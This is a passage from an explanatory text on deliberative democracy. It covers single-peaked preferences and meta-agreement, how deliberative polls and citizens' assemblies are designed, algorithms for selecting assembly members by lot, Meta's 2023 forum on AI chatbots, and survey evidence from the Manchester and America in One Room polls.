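List and colleagues take this as evidence that learning, and not just cue-taking, caused the change. The comparison isn't an experiment, and people who finish with more knowledge may differ in other ways, such as education. But the two groups started out with similar values of S, and the gap between them grew from 0.03 to 0.12.

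The Australian poll helps explain how S can fall. Beforehand, the ordering that fitted most people had a directly elected president in the middle, between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen. Afterwards, the best-fitting ordering had the appointed president in the middle, and the appointed president replaced the elected one as the Condorcet winner. Many of the less informed participants kept rankings that fitted the old ordering, so they no longer counted towards S. People who had not attended the event still preferred an elected president when interviewed later, which suggests that the event caused the change.

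S may have risen partly because more people formed a first choice. Only 149 of the 232 SWEPCO participants had a first choice among the policies beforehand, compared with 224 afterwards. List and colleagues don't count a person without a first choice as having single-peaked preferences, so S can rise as people make up their minds, even if their rankings become no more alike. Among those who did have a first choice, the share who fitted the best ordering fell from about 63% to 58%. This share also fell slightly for the CPL and WTU policies, but it rose clearly for the HL&P and SPS policies, all three sets of goals, and revenue sharing (from 57% to 82%).

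The thirteen cases are also less varied than they look, because nine come from Texas electricity polls, and three of those polls supply two cases each. Most of the polls had no control group, though an experiment within the New Haven poll linked the rise on revenue sharing to the discussions themselves.

All thirteen cases had a Condorcet winner before deliberation, so the polls contain no example of deliberation producing a winner where there had been none. This is unsurprising if cycles are as rare as Mackie holds. Even if every ranking were equally likely, a large group would lack a Condorcet winner only about 9% of the time with three options and 25% with five, according to a working paper of the same title by List, Luskin and colleagues (2006). List and colleagues present deliberation as protection against cycles that might arise in other circumstances. Its more visible effect was to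 change the winner in eight of the thirteen cases.

### Disputes about meta-agreement

In a 2004 comment on Dryzek and List's *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, the economist Jonathan Aldred agreed that much of the supposed conflict between the two theories was illusory, but doubted that a common dimension was enough to make preferences single-peaked. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, recount two of his counterexamples. People might agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours don't run from less to more. Hair length does, but someone might like both very short and very long hair and dislike anything in between.

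In their reply, Dryzek and List admitted some ambiguity in their discussion of Arrow's independence condition, but they rejected Aldred's broader account of how deliberative democracy and social choice theory fit together, which they thought would give deliberative democrats "a bad excuse to dismiss social choice theory altogether".

Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, are not convinced by a common answer to the hair-length example, that the person must really be judging by something else, such as how fashionable a haircut looks. They argue that two things can be good separately and bad together. For example, friends choosing a restaurant might all agree that the question is how exotic the food should be, and one of them might reasonably enjoy Bavarian food and Japanese food but not a mixture of the two.

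The three tuition voters who caused the cycle may be in a similar position. They can accept that the issue is how much to spend and still think a loan scheme is worse than both doing nothing and abolishing fees. Discussion might change their minds, but they would not be irrational if it didn't.

Ottonelli and Porello argue that meta-agreement may be even harder to reach than ordinary agreement. If everyone in the energy example cared only about cleanliness and agreed on which sources were cleanest, they would all rank the options identically. To disagree along a single dimension, they need two values, such as cheapness and cleanliness, and must believe that ranking the options by one exactly reverses the ranking by the other. They also need to agree on what each policy would do. If wind power were both cheaper and cleaner than coal, there would be no trade-off between the two values to organise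 the debate.

This is a serious problem for the theory that discussion works through complete meta-agreement, but less so for the practical claim about cycles, since it may be enough for most people's rankings to fit roughly the same line. Cycles can also be impossible without any such line. List points to a weaker condition from Amartya Sen: every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. But it is harder to explain why discussion would produce this pattern, which is partly why theorists have concentrated on single-peaked preferences.

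Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) defend a broader kind of meta-consensus, which can concern values and beliefs as well as preferences. They argue that it is compatible with lasting disagreement in people's actual views.

### Models in which discussion helps or hurts

Black proved that single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, but whether discussion produces such preferences depends on how people respond to each other. Curato et al. therefore overstate the case when they write that Miller, Dryzek and List "demonstrated formally" that deliberation can make preferences single-peaked.

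*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which rational deliberation tended to bring preferences closer to being single-plateaued, meaning that people can be indifferent between several neighbouring options at the top of their ranking. When people can express indifference, this pattern makes consistent majorities possible. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that the usual explanation, meta-agreement, does not account for this shift.

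They also found that deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, whether or not they reached meta-agreement. The tuition example illustrates how a partial change of mind can do harm. Suppose two voters have switched, making y the winner. One of them then listens to the supporters of free tuition and decides it would be better than loans after all, but still wants no change most. The cycle returns, even though this voter has moved closer to other people's views.

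Roy and Abou Zeid suggest that, in these simulations, people's willingness to reach a consensus may matter more than a shared understanding of the issue. An earlier simulation, in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), also produced more consistent majorities through conformity. Its voters adjusted their rankings to the majority view among others with similar rankings. Cycles were as likely as before when voters responded only to people whose rankings were very close to their own. They became less likely when voters responded to a wider range of people, but fewer different rankings survived. Some of the gain in consistency therefore came from a loss of diversity, as Elster feared would happen in discussion.

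List has proved an impossibility theorem about discussion itself. It treats deliberation as a function that turns everyone's initial rankings into new ones, and asks for five things:

- It works for any initial rankings.
- Everyone ends up with a proper ranking.
- A group that starts out unanimous stays unanimous.
- People do not always ignore their own initial views.
- People's final preferences between two options depend only on the group's initial preferences between those two.

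With three or more options, the only function that meets all five conditions leaves every ranking unchanged. The last condition is the easiest to give up, since hearing what people think of free tuition could reasonably affect someone's choice between loans and no change. But giving it up may let participants influence others by misrepresenting their own preferences, so the problem of strategic voting can reappear in the discussion.

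Tests with real people remain scarce. In 2017 List considered it an open question whether discussion would have the same effect on other issues or in an entire electorate. Cozic and Roy (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on deliberation and aggregation, describe a more recent field study in which Mariam Maki and colleagues instead compared two ways of combining people's preferences into collective choices about ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature. Deliberation had a stronger influence under a rule similar to the Borda count than under majority voting based on the median, so the effect of discussion on the outcome can depend on how the organisers count the votes.

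## How a deliberative poll or citizens' assembly is designed

Organisers count votes only at the end of a mini-public. Before that, they choose whom to invite, what to tell participants, who speaks and for how long, and whether to ask the group to reach agreement, and any of these choices can change the result.

James Fishkin argues in *When the People Speak* (2009) that democratic reformers face a trilemma. They want political equality, mass participation, and deliberation, but achieving any two makes the third difficult. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote, but most of them have little reason to study the question, as Downs explained. Open public meetings can combine participation with discussion, but they attract people who already care about the issue. A mini-public combines equality with deliberation by giving each citizen the same chance of a place in a small group,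 but nearly all citizens are left out.

### The steps of a deliberative poll

The organisers of a deliberative poll first survey a random sample, before its members have read or discussed anything, because people may later misremember what they used to think. The survey includes people who later decline the invitation to take part, so the organisers can check whether their opinions differ from those of the people who attend. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes two polls for Meta in which respondents rated each proposal from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion". That option makes people less likely to invent a view, as Bishop's respondents did when asked about a law that didn't exist.

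The organisers then invite members of the sample to the event. An open meeting would draw the people with the strongest feelings. The *Participatory Methods Toolkit* singles out the deliberative poll for trying to recruit a scientific random sample instead. Meta's participants were also paid, which helps people who could not otherwise afford to attend.

Everyone who accepts receives briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. These help participants have an informed discussion, but organisers could also use them to tilt the result. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab therefore makes the materials public, and organisers usually have an advisory committee vet them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, such a committee vetted the materials on 38 proposals and also provided many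 of the experts. An argument that the committee overlooked in the materials could therefore easily be missing from the expert panel too.

At the event, the organisers assign people to small groups at random, since participants might otherwise sit with people like themselves. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil and encourages quiet members to speak. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises Stanford's guidelines, which forbid moderators to express opinions, add information or ask for a show of hands. A show of hands would reveal which side was ahead, and Elster feared that people would drift towards that side. Moderators may not correct false statements either. This protects their neutrality, but an error can survive unless another participant, the briefing or an expert contradicts it.

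Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. The panel can resolve factual disputes that the group could not, and including competing experts guards against any one expert's bias. Because the groups write the questions, the panelists have to address what participants want to know.

Finally, participants answer the original questions again in private. They don't have to defend their answers to the group or compromise so that the group can finish a report. Fishkin and Luskin call the briefing, small groups and expert sessions together the "deliberative treatment", a term borrowed from experiments. Because participants receive all three, the two surveys alone cannot show which part changed their minds.

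### How the other formats differ

Members of a citizens' assembly draft recommendations in their own words, so they can propose something the organisers had not thought of. In a deliberative poll, if the organisers leave a good option off the questionnaire, they may never learn how many people would have preferred it. The OECD advises that assembly members aim for common ground and that the public authority respond to each recommendation with reasons.

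The sizes and lengths below are Česnulaitytė's averages. Multiplying them gives a rough idea of how much of its members' time each format takes.

| Format | People | Days | Person-days | Output | Is agreement sought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | 360 | Private survey answers | No |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 1,690 | Detailed recommendations | Common ground, usually followed by a majority vote |
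| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 140 | Recommendations | Common ground |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 60 | Recommendations | Yes, usually from everyone |

An assembly takes about twelve times as much of each member's time as a deliberative poll, and almost five times as much across all members. The extra time allows deeper work, but each additional day is likely to put off people with young children or inflexible jobs.

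Small panels are also more likely to be unrepresentative by chance. If organisers drew 16 people purely by lot from a population that is half female, there would be about a one in five chance that one sex took at least 11 seats. In a random sample of 226, an imbalance of the same proportion would practically never happen. Organisers of smaller mini-publics therefore use quotas.

### Choosing the members by lot

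Sortition usually has two stages. Organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool. The organisers then draw the panel from this pool by lot, subject to quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports typical response rates of 2 to 5% and notes that some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to accept.

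Suppose organisers write to 2,000 people, 30% of them graduates, to fill a panel of 20:

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 600 | 1,400 |
| Volunteers | 60 | 40 |
| Seats under the quota | 6 | 14 |
| Chance of a seat for each volunteer | 10% | 35% |
| Chance of a seat for each letter | 1% | 1% |

A plain lottery would give each of the 100 volunteers a 20% chance, but on average graduates would get 12 of the 20 seats, twice their share of the population. The quota corrects this by making a non-graduate volunteer 3.5 times as likely to get a seat as a graduate volunteer. Whether that is unfair depends on whether one compares the chances of volunteers or of everyone who was sent a letter, since a letter to a graduate is as likely to lead to a seat as a letter to anyone else.

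The assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had quotas in four to eight categories, such as age, gender and education. Even finding a panel that satisfies all of them is a hard computational problem. Older programs filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a conflict with the quotas later. They usually found a valid panel, but they did not control anyone's chance of being on it.

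Flanigan and colleagues tested one of these programs, LEGACY, on ten real pools. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. These volunteers tended to have many over-represented characteristics. In the typical pool, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for this, such a person would have to volunteer a hundred times as often as the average person, which is impossible if the average person volunteers 2 to 5% of the time.

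The researchers' own program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It gives each panel on a list a probability, and a volunteer's chance is the total probability of the panels that include them. There are far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and finds the fairest probabilities for those. It then keeps adding the panel that would most improve fairness until no other panel would help.

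| Organisation running the lottery | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

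Across the ten pools, the member least likely to be selected under LEXIMIN had 26 to 65% of the average chance. The Sortition Foundation, which had previously used LEGACY, had selected more than 40 panels with LEXIMIN by June 2021.

### What equal chances leave open

Giving each person a fair chance of selection does not determine who sits with whom. Suppose a pool consists of two women, Ana and Beth, and two men, Carl and Dan, and the panel needs one of each sex. If the organisers toss a coin to choose between Ana with Carl and Beth with Dan, everyone has a 50% chance of selection. Choosing at random among all four possible pairs also gives everyone a 50% chance, but it makes it possible for Ana to sit with Dan. Because LEXIMIN stops once it has found fair chances, it tends to use a small number of panels, as the coin toss does.

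de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose making the choice of panel as random as possible. They measure randomness by entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each panel. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the choice among four pairs has 2 bits. When quotas are the only constraint, maximum entropy means that every valid panel is equally likely. Organisers could get the same result by drawing a panel at random, checking the quotas and starting again if it fails, but this would take far too long. De Azevedo and Gölz found a faster method, which worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries.

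The extra randomness of maximum entropy makes the lowest individual chance of selection smaller than under LEXIMIN. In the 47 lotteries where the methods could be compared, the lowest chance averaged 8.0% under LEXIMIN, 3.4% under maximum entropy and 2.1% under LEGACY. But maximum entropy produced more varied panels, with about a tenth more distinct combinations of characteristics than LEXIMIN. A third version is designed to match LEXIMIN's individual chances and make everything else as random as possible. It kept nearly all the variety, but it was slow and often did not fully reach the target chances within the time limit.

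Volunteers report their own characteristics, so they can lie about them. In the example with 2,000 letters, a graduate who claims not to have a degree raises their chance of selection from 10% to about 34%. De Azevedo and Gölz cite a proof that, in large pools, such a lie can raise a volunteer's chance under LEXIMIN from almost nothing to near certainty. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, no method limits this gain more than maximum entropy does.

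*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) treats transparency as a further aim. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn LEXIMIN's probabilities into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, some of them repeated. Lottery machines drew three digits in public to choose a panel, and volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them. Someone on 47 panels had a 4.7% chance. This is harder with maximum entropy, because so many panels are possible. With a pool of 1,000 and a random list of 10,000 panels, a volunteer's share of the list could differ from their intended chance by up to 2.5 percentage points. The average chance for a panel of 50 would be 5%, so the list could look unfair even though the full procedure was not.

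Better algorithms cannot correct for characteristics that the quotas leave out. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) summarises a policy brief from the European Union's EU-CIEMBLY project, which warns that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups face combined barriers. The brief recommends practical help such as childcare, transport and digital training, which could change who volunteers as well as who gets picked.

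Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the LEXIMIN research, describes quotas as only "supposedly" compensating for an unrepresentative pool. In the example, only 40 of the 1,400 non-graduates volunteered. If those 40 are unusually interested in politics, the panel will have the right number of non-graduates, but they won't be typical of non-graduates in general.

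In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to choose municipalities before people can be drawn by lottery. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses data from the German assembly on nutrition to test ways of limiting the number of municipalities while keeping the number of invitation letters each one receives roughly proportional to its population. Some selected members drop out on or around the first day, which can upset the quotas. Organisers can call up replacements or, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes, choose a panel that would still be representative after some members had left.

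### Who took part in Meta's 2023 forum

Meta's forum, for example, selected participants without letters or quotas. The polling firm YouGov interviewed people in four countries and asked whether they would like to join a weekend of online discussion about AI chatbots. The organisers then randomly assigned those who were interested to either the forum or a control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
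|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who finished | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

These figures come from the table in Chang and colleagues' report. The report's text gives the number of people interviewed in Spain as 3,897, but this is probably a typing error, because only 3,987 fits the total of 16,344 and the reported Spanish participation rate of 10.4%.

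About a third of the people interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited took part in the forum. These participants made up 9.5% of the people interviewed. That is higher than the 2 to 5% who answer letters, but the rates are not directly comparable because YouGov's respondents had already volunteered for its survey panel. Participants had selected themselves three times, by joining the panel, expressing interest and turning up.

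Drawing the control group from interested people removes the first two sources of difference between it and the participants. It doesn't remove the third, because answering another survey is much less demanding than giving up a weekend. Among controls, 74% finished, compared with 39% of the people invited to the forum. In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began, when chance alone would produce about two. In each of the other countries, they differed on one to three. Chang and colleagues point out that the German gaps were modest, at most 1.1 points on the ten-point scale, and that the two groups were on the same side of each issue.

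YouGov then weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race, counting some people more than others so that the totals matched the population on these characteristics. Chang and colleagues first report that 68% of the US participants had some tertiary education, but a later table gives 62%. They don't explain the difference, which may be due to weighting. Weighting would produce this drop if each of these participants counted as about 0.9 of a person and everyone else as about 1.2.

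Weighting can correct an imbalance like this if the less educated people who took part hold similar views to those who did not. That is a large assumption when fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part. For example, YouGov did not report weighting by interest in AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and if such people were more willing to take part, they would probably still be over-represented after weighting.

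Weighting is applied afterwards, so it also cannot change what participants heard in their discussions. If a group contained too few people without a college education, its members heard fewer of those people's arguments. Weighting cannot make up for very small numbers either. Chang and colleagues report that support for one proposal was 30 to 40 points lower among Spaniards with only primary education than among other Spaniards. But only 0.98% of the Spanish participants, about four people, were in that category.

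The recruitment figures support only the claim that participants resembled the population on the characteristics YouGov used for weighting. Chang and colleagues go further, calling the participants "highly representative" and the results generalisable to each country's population.

### Moderation without a moderator

The forum's small groups met on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video system that automates much of a moderator's job. Gelauff and colleagues, who helped build it, count more than 30,000 users between 2018 and 2025. Their study, dated October 2026, describes how the platform works but doesn't compare its performance with that of other platforms.

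The platform assigns people at random to rooms, ideally of 8 to 15, as they arrive. Latecomers often end up together, so assignment isn't fully random. Anyone who wants to speak presses a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. The person at the front can speak for 45 seconds, then the microphone passes to the next person. Others can interrupt for 15 seconds, mainly to report a technical problem or ask for clarification. The developers tried a weighted queue that shared out speaking time slightly more equally, but users preferred a queue they could understand.

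If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone receives a prompt to contribute. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which a human moderator could not easily deliver in a room. AI software uses a live transcript to identify which argument from the briefing the group has discussed least, and some prompts mention that argument. These prompts make the discussion more balanced if the briefing was balanced, but they can't supply an argument that the briefing left out.

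Participants can call a vote on whether to move to the next topic. The group moves on if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, vote in favour. Otherwise, the platform usually ends the topic once it has taken 120% of its allotted time. At the end, each participant can propose a question for the experts. The group ranks the questions with a Borda count, edits them and votes on which two to submit. Software can then group similar questions from different rooms so the expert panel can begin within minutes.

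If a word filter or an automatic toxicity score flags a remark as possibly abusive, the platform polls the other participants and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can message, mute or remove the speaker. Unlike some AI mediators, the platform doesn't draft statements of the group's opinion.

Gelauff and colleagues cite two randomised trials that compared online with in-person discussion. In Finland, researchers assigned people to in-person groups with a human moderator, video calls with a human moderator, or the platform without a human moderator, and opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. A trial in Nepal, which used an audio-only version, had mostly the same result. The similar shifts in opinion are reassuring, but they don't establish that the discussions were equally good.

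Moving online removes the cost of travel, hotels, venues and catering, and the platform removes the cost of training moderators. Organisers still have to pay for recruitment and participants' time. Gelauff and colleagues do not estimate the saving. People with caring duties or limited mobility may find it easier to attend from home, but others lack a quiet room, a good connection or computer skills. Participants also miss the conversations over coffee and meals, which the developers have not managed to reproduce online. Attendance can be less reliable because an online event demands less commitment.

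The 2023 forum scheduled 3.8 hours of small-group discussion per participant. According to Gelauff and colleagues' records, 1,602 people spent a total of 3,243 hours in the rooms, or about two hours each. The totals don't show whether people missed sessions or their groups finished early. Even if somebody had been speaking throughout the 328 hours scheduled across all rooms, the average participant would have spoken for about 12 minutes, or 16 turns.

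Cheaper discussion might resolve Fishkin's trilemma. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a Deliberation Day, on which citizens across the country would discuss the main issues shortly before an election. Gelauff and colleagues suggest that an online version could replace venues and most moderators with servers, but they expect attendance to remain a problem. In Meta's forum, 61% of the people who had expressed interest and were invited did not take part. Unless nearly everyone attended a Deliberation Day, those who did would probably be the people most interested in politics, so the event would increase participation but reduce equality.

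## Surveys before and after deliberation

Most claims that deliberation changes minds rest on comparing participants' answers to surveys before and after deliberation in deliberative polls. Organisers attribute the difference to the event, but opinions can change for other reasons between the two surveys, and some polls have dealt with this much better than others.

### What a control group removes

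The table below compares support for free tuition in the Pennsylvania poll with invented results for a control group that answered the same two questionnaires at the same times:

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| Controls (invented) | 62% | 57% | −5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

The controls took part in no discussion, so something else must have moved them. News of a state budget deficit might have cut support by 3 points. The first questionnaire might have started people thinking about the cost of free tuition, cutting it by another 2. Survey researchers call this effect of earlier questions panel conditioning. If the news and the questionnaire affected participants in the same way, they explain 5 of the 12 points, and the event explains the other 7. This calculation is called difference in differences:

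(−12) − (−5) = −7

The controls started 3 points higher than the participants, but the subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. If the participants followed the news more closely, the deficit might have moved them by 6 points instead of 3, and the true effect of the event would be only 4 points. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because nobody can observe what the participants would have thought if they had stayed at home.

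Controls also have to answer both questionnaires. Some organisers have instead interviewed a new random sample at the end of the deliberation. Comparing this sample with the original one can show the effect of outside events but not of panel conditioning, because the new respondents are answering for the first time.

### The first British poll

The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, had no control group. Its 301 participants spent a weekend discussing what to do about crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell 2002) reports that they came from a random sample of 869 people, interviewed with a response rate of 74%. Participants differed significantly from those who stayed at home on 14 of 102 questions, when chance would produce about five, and most of the differences were small. The clearest difference was in knowledge, as participants were already 7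 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer to each of five of the eight factual questions before the event.

The questionnaire covered 49 policies and three disputed factual claims, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer changed significantly on 35 of these 52 questions, far more than the two or three expected by chance. The examples below use a five-point scale, where 5 is the strongest support.

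| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 |
| Let courts hear that a suspect stayed silent | 3.39 | 2.96 |
| Only warn a child who commits a first burglary | 3.24 | 3.60 |
| Have firmer discipline in schools | 4.28 | 4.44 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

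Luskin and colleagues reported that participants became less punitive and more protective of suspects' rights after deliberating, but that their support for the death penalty and for harsher prison conditions hardly changed.

Participants also learned a good deal about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. The share who knew that it had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. But the average score on three general questions about British politics, such as the number of members of parliament, fell from 50% to 49%. This suggests that participants learned from the event rather than by looking up answers after seeing the questionnaire, since they would probably have looked up the political answers too. The two facts with the largest gains are both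 arguments for sending fewer people to prison, the direction in which opinions moved.

Many people can change their answers without changing the average. The average answer on the death penalty fell by only 0.01, yet 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Luskin and colleagues count such changes as a sign that deliberation worked. But Converse found that many people change their answers between interviews without any deliberation, and the study had no control group to show how many of the 42% would have changed theirs anyway. The changes in averages are better evidence, because random changes tend to cancel out.

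Luskin and colleagues also wanted to show that learning had caused the changes. They grouped the policies into five areas and compared people by how many of seven factual questions they got right at the end. In four areas, people who got all seven right moved about 7 to 10% of the scale further in the direction of the whole sample than people who got none right. They used final scores because people who start with high scores cannot show much improvement. But they note that scores from before the event predicted the changes about equally well, so the result does not show whether the people who moved further had learned a lot at the event or already knew a lot.

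If the small groups had mainly pushed their members further towards the side they already leaned to (group polarisation), most group averages would have moved away from the middle of the scale. Across 20 groups and five policy areas, this happened in only 46 of 100 cases. But the results differed sharply by topic, with all 20 groups moving towards the middle on police powers and all 20 moving away from it on social causes of crime, such as how much time parents spend with their children. When every group moves the same way, the most likely cause is something they had in common, such as the briefing, the expert panels or the arguments that people everywhere find convincing.

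### America in One Room in 2019

The first America in One Room event had a control group and took place among a much more divided public. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three completed the final survey. The research organisation NORC recruited them from its national survey panel, along with 844 controls who answered essentially the same questionnaires over about the same period.

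Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, concentrated on the 26 that divided the parties most sharply. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side as their party's strongest supporters or opponents. These are the average ratings for eight of the proposals:

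| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 | 2.92 | 2.41 |
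| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Pay public college tuition for those who can't afford it | 7.58 | 6.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 | 4.99 | 3.82 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 | 7.94 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

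Support for some proposals changed by about 40 percentage points over a single weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. Among Democrats, support for the newborn bonds, a proposal from one of the party's presidential candidates, fell from 62% to 21%.

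Fishkin and colleagues count 22 proposals on which the parties moved closer together, although the averages in their tables show a narrower gap on 23. The control group changed very little, and relative to it the participants depolarised significantly on 20 proposals. One of these was the trade agreement, which the average member of each party supported after deliberating.

The parties seldom moved towards each other. On immigration, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who usually moved further left. On the economy, Democrats became less enthusiastic about several expensive programmes. Fishkin and colleagues count an issue as depolarised if the parties' averages get closer, even when both move in the same direction. The gap on newborn bonds nearly halved because support fell more among Democrats than among Republicans, whose support was already so low that it could not fall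 much further.

The people who had started at 0 or 10 in line with their party also moved, and the gap between the two sides shrank on all 26 proposals. Democrats who had given the newborn bonds a 10, for example, gave them an average of 4.6 afterwards. A person at 10 can only stay there or go down, so even random variation in answers lowers the group's average, an effect called regression to the mean. It also affects controls who started at 0 or 10, so subtracting the controls' change corrects for it. All 26 results remained significant after this correction.

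### Feelings towards opponents

Participants also rated how warmly they felt towards each party, on a "feeling thermometer" where higher numbers are warmer. The results provide a real difference in differences:

| | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats rating Republicans | 19.5 | 32.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | +13.8 |
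| Republicans rating Democrats | 20.2 | 34.6 | 19.5 | 19.1 | +14.9 |

Both parties still felt rather cold towards each other after deliberating. Their ratings of their own side changed little, so almost all of the improvement came from disliking the other side less.

Fishkin and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice best when they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have institutional support. In Dallas, participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend and had to agree on questions for the experts. If this explanation is right, some of the warmth came from working together rather than from the political arguments. A weekend spent on another shared task might then have had a similar effect, and comparing participants with a control group that stays at home can't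 rule this out.

Participants with more extreme policy views warmed more toward the other party. Democrats who gave a 0 or a 10 on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24, while those who gave no 0s or 10s raised theirs only from 37 to 40. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that people with extreme views had the least prior contact with the other side. But they also started with the lowest ratings, and the figures cover only participants, so regression to the mean may explain part of the difference.

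### Ten months and a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups until after the presidential election of November 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked about the proposals again in July 2020. The participants' average scores were:

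| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had faded. On immigration, 0.34 points of the 1.17-point shift remained, and on foreign policy only 0.16 of 1.00. The shift on health care seems to have lasted, but the long-term effects on policy views appeared to "wash out" when the researchers compared participants with controls. The warmer feelings towards the other party had faded similarly.

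The organisers reply that a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. Participants can be expected to drift back towards their earlier views once they return to their usual friends and news sources. This is a reasonable defence of the poll as advice to a government. But a government that acts on the advice will face a public that mostly never held the considered opinion, and even the participants may no longer hold it. The researchers concede that this fading is a problem for anyone who hopes to make society as a whole more deliberative.

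Some effects on political engagement seemed to last. Participants were more likely than controls to follow the campaign closely and to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They also became more likely to know which parties controlled the House and the Senate. This knowledge had not risen over the weekend, so they had apparently kept learning at home. The researchers call the combination a "civic awakening".

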